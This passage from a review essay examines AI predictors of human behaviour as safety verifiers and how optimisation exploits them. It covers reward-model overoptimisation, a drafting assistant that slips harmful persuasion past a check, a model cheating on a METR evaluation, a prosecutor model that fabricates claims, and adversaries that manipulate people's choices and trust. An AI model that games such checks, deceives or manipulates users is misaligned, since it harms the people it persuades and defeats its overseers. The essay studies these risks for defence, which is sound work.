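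If matching outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism, the network's internal activity might offer better evidence. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans. For 94 people doing the two-step task, it predicted the scans better than untuned Llama's activity did. For five people reading sentences, the improvement in correlation was only 0.007, with a confidence interval from almost zero to 0.013. Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without task-specific fine-tuning can also align closely with brain activity. A shared mechanism could explain such a match, but so could the similar information that people and models receive about the task, even on its own. The scans therefore lend very little support to step 2.

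Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) make a more radical argument in *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*. They imagine a demon, named after the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, that can write down a perfect description of any task, including the procedure the agent uses. The demon compares all 12,720 pairs of Centaur's 160 experiments and finds every pair identical. The stories differ, but in each experiment Centaur reads the beginning of a story about somebody in an experiment and predicts how it continues.

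The conclusion depends heavily on counting the agent's procedure as part of the task. By that standard, a program that forecasts the weather by solving the same equations every day has only one task, whether it forecasts a drought or a hurricane. Orr and colleagues also grant that Centaur may be a step towards better statistical predictions of some behaviour. A verifier needs the predictor to read about the user and forecast what comes next, so being a reader of stories is not in itself a defect. But the description suggests that such a predictor will do best when the user's situation resembles one that people have written about, and might fail when it doesn't. The digital twins of Peng and colleagues are consistent with this, since they reproduced the default effect only in its famous version.

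### Extracting a theory from a network

The usual reply to these critics is that an opaque network can help researchers find a readable theory. Binz and colleagues demonstrate one way to do this, scientific regret minimisation, which Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths introduced in 2020.

The method addresses a familiar difficulty. Every theory of behaviour fails to predict some responses, and a researcher looking at the failures cannot easily tell whether the theory has left something out or the person chose at random. An accurate network helps to separate the two. If the network predicted a response and the theory did not, then the response was predictable, and the theory is missing something. For each response, the researcher calculates

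ln p(network) − ln p(theory),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to what the person did. If the network gave 0.9 and the theory 0.1, the difference is about 2.2, and the response deserves a closer look. If both gave 0.5, the difference is zero.

Binz and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which people chose between two products. Four experts had rated each product as good (1) or bad (0), and some experts were more reliable than others. The original study had considered three strategies. People might weight each rating by the expert's reliability, count all ratings equally, or follow the most reliable expert who preferred one product to the other.

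The researchers first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason, to explain the participants' choices. It suggested, among other things, that people count the good ratings and consult the best expert only to break a tie. As a formal model, this theory fitted better than any of the three original strategies. They measured fit by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The new theory scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the theory left much predictable behaviour unexplained.

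They then inspected the ten responses for which Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all of them, the person had chosen the product with fewer good ratings, which a more reliable expert had favoured. Evidently people did not wait for a tie before giving the better experts more say. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average:

weights = σ × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ) × (1, 1, 1, 1).

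The first list gives so much weight to the best expert that the other three together cannot outvote them, and the second treats all four experts equally. The parameter σ sets the balance for each person.

For someone with σ = 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose only the best expert likes product A. If the two weakest experts like product B, A wins by 1 to 0.7. If all three weaker experts like B, B wins by 1.3 to 1. The earlier theory predicts B in both cases, because B has more good ratings. The refined theory scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur, and can be written on one line.

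This is an impressive result for so little work. Conventional scientific regret minimisation could not have produced it, because the method normally needs a large dataset from the experiment in question to train the network, and this experiment had fewer than 100 participants. However, the researchers found the ten misses and calculated the final score on the same participants, so the refined theory still needs to be tested on new ones.

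Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine simple rules instead of following a weighted-additive strategy, but their formula is itself a weighted sum of the ratings. It improves on a particular weighted sum, with weights fixed in advance at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. People might be combining two rules, or they might be adding up ratings with weights that fall at a different rate, and the same equation would describe both. Extracting a readable formula therefore does not establish what people are doing, although an auditor can at least see exactly what the formula predicts for any set of ratings.

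For step 2, scientific regret minimisation has a more serious limitation, which is that it cannot detect errors the network and the theory share. It finds responses that the network predicts better than the theory does, so it can bring a readable theory up to the standard of the network. But if both give a probability of 0.1 to what people actually do when they see a new kind of message, the difference is zero and the method does not flag the response.

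Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, used readable models to describe an opaque network. Their network predicted 72.3 per cent of people's choices among four options with changing rewards. A standard reward-learning model predicted 68.2 per cent, and a network given people's past choices but not their rewards predicted 69.9 per cent. They then simulated situations in which the two simpler models disagreed and checked which one the main network matched. It matched the reward-learning model when one option was clearly best, but when the options were close it tended to continue patterns in the person's choices, as the model without rewards did. An auditor could use this technique to find out what a predictor responds to, but the findings apply to people only where the network matches their behaviour.

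### Networks built to be read

Researchers can constrain a network from the start instead of interpreting a large one afterwards. Peterson and colleagues did this with their mixture of theories, which models choices between gambles. A model of learning must also carry information from one trial to the next. If it carries only one number for each option, a researcher can plot the new number against the old one and see the entire learning rule. The standard reward-learning model, for example, gives a straight line for each size of reward.

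In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) used this idea to find which parts of a hand-built theory were wrong. In their experiment, 862 people repeatedly chose among four options whose rewards drifted over time. The researchers started with the best hand-built model they could find and relaxed its assumptions one after another, replacing equations with small networks. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted for people outside the training data. Guessing would score 25%.

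| Model | Choices predicted (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Best hand-built model | 60.6 |
| Same structure, with learned equations | 60.8 |
| Learning can also depend on the values of the other options | 65.4 |
| Learning can also depend on a separate memory of past trials | 68.3 |
| Unconstrained recurrent network | 68.3 |

The improvement came from changing what information the model could store. Letting networks learn the equations barely helped, and the rule they learned for rewards was nearly as linear as the hand-built one, which is good evidence that the form of the equations was not the problem. The hand-built model keeps a running estimate of each option's value and discards the rewards that produced it. The most successful hybrid, Memory-ANN, has a memory separate from its value estimates that can hold information about both recent and distant trials.

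Memory-ANN is still much more restricted than the unconstrained network. It processes rewards and the person's choices in separate parts, neither of which receives the other's input, and adds their outputs. These restrictions did not make its predictions worse on this task, and each is a claim about how people learn that other researchers can test.

The hybrid also shows where the simpler theory goes wrong. Suppose one option gives 40 points and then 60, and another gives 80 and then 60. A running average favours the second option, because its earlier reward was higher. People were more likely to stay with an option whose reward had just risen, as if they expected it to keep rising. Memory-ANN reproduced this preference when Eckstein and colleagues let it play the task by itself, and the hand-built model showed the reverse. This finding helps with step 2 in a way that a score of 60.6 per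 cent cannot, because a verifier who knew it could predict that a running-average model will underestimate the appeal of any option whose rewards are rising, even in reward sequences that nobody has tested.

There is some evidence that Memory-ANN captures something real about people. One feature of its memory, which tracks how strongly the model is currently responding to rewards, was related to how quickly participants chose, even though the training data contained no response times. But Memory-ANN is only partly readable. Its memory consists of many numbers, which Eckstein and colleagues had to summarise by the main directions in which they vary. The first direction has a clear interpretation, but several others affect how the model processes rewards in overlapping ways. The model's simulated participants also cycled through all four options less often than real ones did.

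The inputs in this experiment were just a number of points and the option chosen. A hybrid for the insurance assistant would first have to turn a message into something a readable rule can use. A language model could read the message and output a likelihood ratio, and a short formula could then update the user's belief. An auditor could check the formula and could make step 1 true by design. If the formula treats any ratio above 3.8 as 3.8, a user who starts at 0.20 can never have a predicted belief above 0.49, whatever the message says. But the auditor would still not know why the language model gave a ratio of 3 to a slanted paraphrase that real readers treat as a 6, which would move their belief from 0.20 to 0.60.

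## What happens when an AI is optimised against the predictor?

Optimising an AI against the predictor means searching for outputs that score well on it. The search finds outputs that deserve their scores, but also outputs that the predictor misjudges in the AI's favour. An auditor may never come across the slanted paraphrase that the predictor scores as a 3 and readers treat as a 6, but an assistant that tries enough paraphrases probably will, because that message passes the safety check and also persuades readers to accept the plan. Robots and other systems that plan with learned models of their surroundings have the same problem. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey that field in *Towards Safe World Models* and warn that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so accurate prediction alone does not establish safety.

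### A thousand drafts

Suppose every message the assistant might send raises the user's belief 0.20 above what the evidence warrants, which is twice what the requirement allows. The predictor's errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.04, so it is typically off by about 0.03, a fifth of the error of several models described so far. A message passes only if the predictor underestimates its effect by at least 0.10, or 2.5 standard deviations, so about 0.6 per cent of messages pass.

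The assistant could instead write N drafts and send one that passes. If the errors on different drafts are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.0062)^N.

| Drafts | Probability that at least one passes (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 99.8 |

The predictor is equally accurate in every row. Its average error is calculated over messages chosen without regard to their predicted scores, whereas the user sees a message chosen because of its score.

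These numbers can arise without anyone intending to deceive. A program that writes drafts until one passes, with no information about why it passed, produces exactly these numbers. A developer who revises a failed assistant and resubmits it for verification is also trying again, and may have good reasons to.

A real assistant would also write honest drafts, so the outcome depends on how it chooses among the drafts that pass the check. Suppose nine drafts in ten have no excess and the tenth has an excess of 0.20. If the assistant picks at random from the drafts that pass, fewer than one in a thousand messages it sends is harmful. If it writes 1,000 drafts and picks the passing draft most likely to sell the plan, and the harmful drafts sell best, it sends a harmful message 46 per cent of the time.

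Independent errors are a strong assumption, because the predictor will probably misjudge similar paraphrases in similar ways. If all 1,000 drafts shared a single error, they would pass or fail together, and the probability that at least one passes would stay at 0.6 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, it would be about 39 per cent. Correlation therefore makes a first success less likely, but once the assistant finds a type of message that the predictor underrates, other messages of that type will tend to pass as well, including messages to later users.

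Random drafting is also a weak form of search. Reinforcement learning builds on earlier attempts by adjusting a system towards outputs that scored highly, so it can reach outputs that a thousand random drafts would be very unlikely to contain.

### What reward models show

For years, developers have optimised language models against reward models, which are learned predictors of human judgment. A reward model is a network that learns from pairs of responses to predict which one a person will prefer. Developers then train a chat assistant to produce responses that it scores highly.

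Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this goes too far. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the people. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised against the proxies, and watched both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, in which a system writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in gold score followed

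R(d) = d(α − βd).

In the formula for the gain, d(α − βd), d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised system's outputs have moved from the original ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so if the gain peaked at 19 responses, it would be gone by about 8,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still fit the data up to n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, d(α − β ln d). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

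Some of the lost gain is simple noise. If true quality X varies normally among responses and the proxy adds independent normal noise Z, the share of an apparent improvement that is real is

Var(X) / [Var(X) + Var(Z)].

When the two variances are equal, half of the improvement is real. In the insurance example, every draft had the same true effect, so Var(X) was zero and the search selected only error. Such noise can shrink the gain but cannot lower the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) formalises a case in which the predictor errs only on features outside its training data.

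Recent results are milder. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to optimise small language models against proxy reward models, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They used two larger reward models to measure true quality. Quality improved and then levelled off, and any later decline was at most 0.10 standard deviations. But 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in true quality. In one run, this share grew from 7 per cent early in training to 39 per cent at the end. A developer who wants a better assistant can accept this plateau, but a verifier who reports the predictor's score has a bigger problem, because the unmatched part of the gain is an error in the report.

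### Errors at the top of the ranking

A predictor can look good on a standard test and still fail under search because the two depend on different parts of its output. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected true value of the winner among N candidates as

V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Here u is a candidate's rank by predicted score, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and Q(u) is the average true value of candidates at that rank. As the number of candidates N grows, the weight N·u^(N−1) concentrates near u = 1. With 64 candidates, nearly half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores, which barely affect an average over all ranks.

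The effect of a longer search depends on how common very large errors are. When errors are normal and independent of true quality, an extremely high score remains evidence of high quality, and more search never lowers the expected quality of the winning candidate. With errors from a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat more large ones, the benefit levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, where large ones are more common still, an extreme score eventually gives no information about quality, and the winner is no better than a random candidate. Even normal errors can make search harmful if they are largest for the worst outputs. In one such simulation, search reduced quality even though the predictor's rank accuracy, which measures how well it orders candidates, was 0.83. This case seems relevant to persuasion, since a predictor will often have been trained on fewer manipulative messages than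 plain ones.

Gui and colleagues examined 13 learned reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the responses in the top eighth of scores were no worse than average. All six exceptions involved writing code. For one of these models, the share of correct programs peaked when it chose between two candidates, and was 5.9 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. For three others, any selection made results worse, with losses reaching 7.6 to 17.1 points. Ordinary rank accuracy predicted which combinations were at risk about as well as a measure designed for the top scores, so conventional tests have some use here.

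These results are reassuring about small searches, but a defect that affects only the top thousandth of scores has little effect until the search reaches about a thousand candidates. Gui and colleagues prove that no finite set of responses can certify a search over more responses than the set contains, so a test with 32 responses would not cover the assistant that chooses from 1,000 drafts.

### A simulated juror

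*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) optimised a persuader directly against a simulated listener. The cases were criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small language model played the prosecutor and had to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played the juror and gave a probability of conviction after each of the prosecutor's three messages. The prosecutor's reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

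After 100 training steps, one prosecutor moved a stubborn juror's belief from 0.10 to 0.96 on average, a shift of 0.86, compared with 0.49 before training. It also invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one, and put more direct pressure on the juror, with sentences such as "I urge you to update your belief". Invented claims and direct pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief. Some legitimate tactics, such as logical appeals, were also associated with larger shifts, and the reward did not distinguish legitimate tactics from the others. The trained models also invented more claims in two settings outside their training, selling a house and giving advice on nutrition.

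To find out whether the fabrication was deliberate, Wei and colleagues asked the prosecutor models whether claims the models had invented were facts about the case. Given the same set of claims, models from later in training mistook more of them for facts. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication was not deliberate. Teaching the models to recognise fabricated claims made them almost perfect at it, but they still used misaligned tactics about as often as before.

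All the jurors were simulated, so the final shift of 0.86 may combine real persuasion with exploitation of the simulation. A simulated juror who responds to "I urge you" resembles the prompted listeners of Moore and colleagues, who were swayed by repetition alone. The insurance assistant would face a somewhat different task. Its reward would come from real sales, and it would need messages that influence people without changing the predictor's output. The Old Bailey experiment shows how readily training finds what a simulated listener responds to, but it did not test how readily training finds messages whose effect on people the simulation misses.

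An evaluation of software skills illustrates how much exploits can distort a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate one model's time horizon, the length of task that it can complete half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that showed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with it counted as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR could give both figures because it had ways of detecting the cheating. A verifier who has only the predictor's score cannot tell which messages pass on their merits and which pass because the predictor made an error.

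### How to game a Bayesian observer

A Bayesian observer model also makes errors that an optimiser can exploit. Suppose its likelihood depends only on which clause the assistant quotes. A flat quotation and an enthusiastic one then get the same likelihood ratio of 3, and the model predicts a belief of 0.43 for both. If real readers of the enthusiastic version reach 0.60, the predicted excess is zero and the real excess is 0.17. The enthusiastic message always passes on the first draft, without needing the chance error that only 0.6 per cent of the harmful messages had in the earlier example.

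Gao and colleagues describe the omission of relevant features as one way optimisation goes wrong. They cite a theoretical result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) that, under certain conditions, omitting features lets the loss grow without bound. In the insurance case, a belief cannot exceed 1, so the excess is at most 0.57, which is still nearly six times the limit.

An optimiser will use a channel that the observer ignores only if something else rewards its use. Wang, Du and colleagues found that their proxies gave responses about the same score whether or not they adopted a wrong answer suggested by the user, although the true quality of those that did was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training did not make this behaviour more common, presumably because it did not raise the score. By contrast, an assistant that earns commission on each sale is rewarded for an enthusiastic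 tone, which the observer does not penalise. A stricter check on what the assistant quotes could make matters worse, since tone would become one of the few remaining ways to increase sales.

Besides tone, such a model leaves out repetition, emotional appeals and the order of the points, all of which may change what readers believe without changing the evidence. The model can also be wrong about how people interpret the evidence itself, as it was in the number game. If an optimiser found examples that lead readers to infer too broad a rule, it could use them to mislead without saying anything false.

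### Which kind of error is worse?

The Bayesian observer's errors are systematic, and most of them follow from its definition. An auditor who reads the likelihood can tell before running any experiment that tone has no effect in the model, and a small comparison of plain and enthusiastic messages would show how much that omission matters. A neural network's errors are more scattered, and its accuracy gives little indication of where they are.

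Wang, Du and colleagues show this with two proxies from different model families that had the same held-out accuracy, 0.798. Language models that they optimised against one proxy made up details about non-existent studies, laws and companies in response to 97 to 100 per cent of test questions. Those optimised against the other left far more ordinary factual questions unanswered, with the share rising from 10 to 67 per cent for one language model and from 21 to 98 per cent for another. The first proxy gave higher scores to confident specifics and the second to displays of diligence, such as explaining how to look something up, but neither checked the facts.

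Some errors are even harder to anticipate. Gui and colleagues had a reward model score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. When the model saw both the question and the answer, searching more candidates caused no statistically supported loss of accuracy. When it saw only the answers, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and was 6 points lower at 256. This loss largely disappeared when they masked the question but kept the usual chat format, which suggests that most of it came from the change in format rather than the missing question. An auditor would have had little reason to suspect the format in advance.

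A Bayesian observer lets through every message that does harm only by routes the model omits. If its likelihood is right, it stops every message that does too much harm by a route the model includes. A neural network may stop most harmful messages in both groups, but a few of almost any type can get through. An AI optimised against the predictor is therefore likely to need less search to get past the Bayesian observer, but to find a greater variety of ways past the network.

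The Bayesian observer seems the worse model to rely on alone when an assistant writes its own prose and has something to gain from a sale. Ten drafts would get a harmful message past the network in the example 6 per cent of the time, but past the observer whenever one of the ten was enthusiastic enough. With thousands of drafts, the network loses this advantage. The observer seems the better model if the assistant can only choose which clauses to quote, in a fixed format. Tone then cannot vary, which leaves only a likelihood to check, and an auditor can read it and experiments can test it. The network would still make scattered errors. With the same error distribution as before, it would pass about 31 of the 5,000 messages on a list if all of them were harmful.

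### How much do the defences help?

A more accurate predictor is harder to beat, but how much harder depends on the shape of its error distribution. For the earlier assistant, whose every message has an excess of 0.20, the table shows how many independent drafts give an even chance that at least one passes. The heavy-tailed column uses a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and all three distributions have the stated standard deviation.

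| Standard deviation of the error | Normal | Laplace | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 111 | 47 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 1,600 | 150 | 130 |
| 0.02 | 2.4 million | 1,600 | 430 |

Halving the predictor's errors makes the necessary search about 20,000 times longer if the errors are normally distributed, but only seven times longer if they are heavy-tailed. A verifier cannot tell which case applies from the average held-out error, and would need to measure people's responses to very many messages to find out.

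More training data help as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much true quality can improve through optimisation against a proxy. The limit grows roughly in proportion to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons in the training data and K is the permitted KL divergence. They tested the dependence on M with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of people, and the square root of ln M fitted the best achievable gains closely. Taken literally, 500 times as much data increases the achievable gain by a factor of only 1.4.

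As the data grow, the amount of search they can support increases faster than the gain. Aouad and colleagues recommend that K increase with ln M, and for best-of-n selection K is about ln n − 1, so the number of drafts can grow roughly in proportion to the data. This is encouraging for a verifier who can collect more data. However, the theory assumes that true quality is normally distributed, and it concerns average quality, so it does not ensure that each message stays within a limit.

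Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies withstood optimisation better, with β falling by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. But large proxies can still fail, since one of the reward models that did harm on the coding task has 340 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also found that a larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one. They warn against extrapolating from this, because the models they used in 2022 were not capable enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately.

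Changes in training can make a predictor more robust. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models in searches of up to 405 candidates. The standard model scored its own selections higher than the other two scored theirs, but a separate gold model rated the standard model's selections lowest and those of a model designed to resist exploitation highest. This improvement was measured only by the gold model, which is itself a learned stand-in for people.

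Developers can also collect new human judgments during optimisation and retrain the predictor on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings diminishing gains. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues derive a formula in which k rounds of retraining add β·d·ln k to the final gold score, so going from 10 rounds to 20 helps only as much as going from one to two. In this formula, retraining does not change the part of the loss that comes from simple noise.

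Wei and colleagues tried penalising the prosecutor for each misaligned tactic. The penalty cut the average number of such tactics by 57 per cent for one model and 55 per cent for another, but with it in place, the shift in the juror's belief improved by only about a quarter during training. Coercive tactics fell more than distortions of the evidence. The same language model played the juror and identified the tactics, so part of the reduction could reflect tactics it failed to recognise.

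The remaining defence is to limit how far optimisation moves the system from the original model. In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the later decline in true quality was 0.067 standard deviations with a loose penalty on that distance, and at most 0.007 with two stricter penalties. Gao and colleagues had found that such a penalty worked like stopping optimisation early and gave no better quality at a given distance. A limit works only if the outputs that the predictor overrates are far from what the system already produces.

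*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows why that condition matters, using a model small enough to calculate exactly. It compares two proxies that each overestimate reward by at most 0.9. The first overrates poor outputs that are rare at the start. With more optimisation, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40, so stopping early would keep most of the gain. The second overrates an output that is already common. Even a tightly restricted search then reduces true reward to about 0.04, while the proxy score is 0.87. A Bayesian observer that ignores tone makes this second kind of error if a sales assistant is usually enthusiastic, and limiting the number of drafts would do little to prevent it.

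## What happens when optimised inputs are tried on real people?

In most experiments on optimising inputs against a predictor, researchers use another network in place of people, so they do not measure the effect on a real audience. In a smaller number of studies, researchers optimised inputs against a model of human behaviour and then tested them on people whose data had not been used to build the model. These studies show how much of the effect predicted for an optimised input occurs in real people. They also show that the kind of predictor a verifier needs can help someone else steer people.

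### An adversary trained on a simulated person

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) first fitted a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of past events from one trial to the next, to people's choices in an ordinary laboratory task. They then froze this network and used reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to push the first network's simulated choices towards a target. They used simulated choices because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials. Finally, new participants did the task while the adversary controlled part of it.

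Each task limited what the adversary could do. In the first, people chose repeatedly between two squares and saw after each choice whether it had earned a reward. The adversary decided when each square would carry a reward, but had to assign exactly 25 to each. In the second, people pressed a key whenever a common symbol appeared and did not press it when a rare one appeared. The adversary could change the order of the symbols but not the number of each.

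The third task was a ten-round game in which people received 20 units per round and decided how much to invest with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner, who was really the adversary, chose what share to pay back. One version of the adversary was designed to earn as much as possible, and another to make the two players' total earnings equal.

| Task | Target | People in training data | People tested | Result |
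|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two squares | Choices of one particular square | 484 | 157 | 70 per cent, against 50 for an even split |
| Key presses | Errors | 770 | 139 | 11.7 per person, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investment game | Adversary's own earnings | 232 | 209 | Significantly higher than with random repayments |
| Investment game | Equal earnings | 232 | 155 | Significantly smaller gap than with random repayments |

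All four attempts moved people in the intended direction. For the two squares, the adversary got 76.4 per cent target choices from the simulated person and 70 per cent from real people, so real people showed about three quarters of the predicted shift away from an even split.

Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the shortfall may reflect differences between the people in the training data and those in the test. When they tried the method on artificial learners that followed a known rule, the adversary got 73.8 per cent from the network and 73.4 per cent from the learners, so optimisation need not cause a shortfall when the network has learned the behaviour well. With people, the 6.4-point shortfall could come from using different participants or from errors in the network that the search exploited, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

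The extra 2.2 errors in the key-press task are a 23 per cent increase. That is a modest effect, though the adversary could change only the order of two symbols and received no information about each person's responses. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors, so it provides little evidence about the least attentive people, whom a safety requirement also has to protect.

Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can push the network into situations absent from its training data, where its predictions will be poor. They kept their networks small, with at most ten units, partly to avoid this. They also propose retraining the network on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process, which they conjecture will often converge.

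### Steering with the wrong model

The task with two squares comes from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. The competition was designed to test whether quantitative models influence choices better than qualitative advice does. Dan and Loewenstein argue that steering choices is also a good way to compare models, because it puts models of any complexity on the same scale.

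In their simulations, the benefit of optimising depended on having the right model. The simulated person followed Q-learning, a standard reward-learning rule that keeps a running estimate of each option's value. A fixed schedule of rewards optimised for that rule produced 64 per cent target choices. A schedule optimised for a different model of choice produced 53 per cent, slightly less than the 55 per cent from a simple, unoptimised schedule based on the power of first impressions.

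Dezfouli and colleagues found something similar when they swapped their adversaries. The adversary trained on Q-learners got only 58.1 per cent from the network fitted to people, and the one trained on human data got 55.2 per cent from a Q-learner.

That last figure should worry a verifier. Suppose a rule allows at most 60 per cent target choices, and the verifier uses the Q-learner as the human model. The adversary trained on human data would pass with about 55 per cent, and people would then choose the target 70 per cent of the time. Nobody designed this adversary to get past the Q-learner. It exploited habits that people have and the Q-learner lacks, so a human model can badly underestimate an influence even when no one is trying to fool it. (A Q-learner fitted to these particular people might have come closer, since the researchers took its parameters from earlier work.)

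People's choices can sometimes be steered without a fitted model of choice. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes a competition entry based on a qualitative idea about what people find attractive. In a contest with 3,521 participants, it produced 69.8 per cent target choices, more than any other entry. It also cost people money, as participants who divided their choices fairly evenly earned an average of 28 rewards and the rest averaged 24.6.

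By contrast, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes that the model-based approach was the most successful in its task. The two conclusions are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how much a quantitative model adds here. But the qualitative entry did about as well as the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a network, although the participants differed and the comparison is loose.

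### An assistant that misleads its team

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversary that acts as an adviser. Twenty-five teams of three students each answered 25 trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. The students first answered individually, then saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had placed on correct answers. For the first ten rounds, the assistant had a fixed accuracy of 75 per cent. For the other fifteen, it gave right or wrong answers chosen to lower the team's score.

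To plan this, the assistant needed a forecast of how far the team would trust it after each success or failure. With 13 teams, the forecast came from a neural network. With the other 12, it came from a cognitive model adapted from a Bayesian account of trust. In that account, a person who has seen n₁ correct answers and n₂ wrong ones has an average trust of

(1 + w₁n₁) / (2 + w₁n₁ + w₂n₂),

where w₁ and w₂ set how strongly the person reacts to successes and failures. With both weights at 1, this is the Bayesian benchmark from *The Belief Update Gate*, with an initial expectation of 0.5 that counts as two observations. The researchers gave humans and the AI separate weights and rescaled the results so that each person's trust in everyone added up to 1.

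The network predicted held-out teams better than the cognitive model did. The cognitive model was less accurate about how people divided their points than a rule that gave everyone an equal share. The attack planned with the network also lowered scores more than the attack planned with the cognitive model (p < 0.05). Compared with the first ten rounds, scores fell significantly under the network's attack (p < 0.01) but not under the cognitive model's (p = 0.12).

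This suggests that predicting people better makes it possible to manipulate them more effectively, but the experiment doesn't test that cleanly. The two attackers had somewhat different objectives, and one planned over the whole game while the other looked five rounds ahead. With only 12 teams, a p-value of 0.12 is also weak evidence that the second attack was harmless, and average scores fell under it too.

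The teams did learn to distrust the assistant, but Musaffar and colleagues judged that this happened only after significant harm. The students saw the correct answer after every round. Someone who has bought an insurance plan may not find out for months whether it covers a treatment, so a bad adviser could keep their trust for much longer.

The researchers also replayed the teams' games to four language models, which had to divide the points themselves. The attacks significantly lowered the scores of all four. Testing with a simulated team would therefore have revealed that the vulnerability existed, although almost anyone who places some trust in the assistant would lose points when it answers wrongly.

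### Altered explanations

An AI can steer a person's decision without changing its recommendation. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) studied people who received a recommendation and an explanation, given as scores for how much each feature of the case had contributed. The participants decided whether a person earned over $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic.

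For each task, Li and Yin fitted a small neural network to the decisions of 42 to 80 people. The networks predicted 65 to 79 per cent of these two-way decisions correctly. Li and Yin then used the networks to find explanations that would push people's decisions against a particular group, such as women in the income task or Black defendants in the reoffending task. They kept the recommendation the same and required the altered scores to still support it overall.

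New participants saw either the altered explanations or standard ones. To measure unfairness, Li and Yin compared error rates between groups. In the reoffending task, for example, a false positive is a prediction that someone will reoffend when they do not, and the decisions are unfair if Black defendants suffer this error more often than white defendants. The altered explanations widened the gap in false positives significantly in the income and reoffending tasks and marginally in the toxicity task. In the bias task, they widened the gap in false negatives.

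Four tasks and two kinds of error give eight possible effects, of which three were clear and one was marginal. The paper's conclusion that people are "easily influenced" by such explanations is therefore a little strong, but the results show that the method can work.

The statistically clearest effect (p < 0.01), though not necessarily the largest, came from the task where the network was least accurate. Evidently a predictor can be wrong about a third of individual decisions and still identify inputs that shift the average. Earlier studies had shown that predictors of people are better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size, and a manipulator may need to know only the direction.

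People rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than the standard ones, so asking users whether an explanation seemed odd would have been a poor safeguard. When Li and Yin used the same technique to encourage correct decisions, accuracy rose significantly in three of the four tasks, and people again gave no sign in their ratings that they had noticed.

### Images that fool networks

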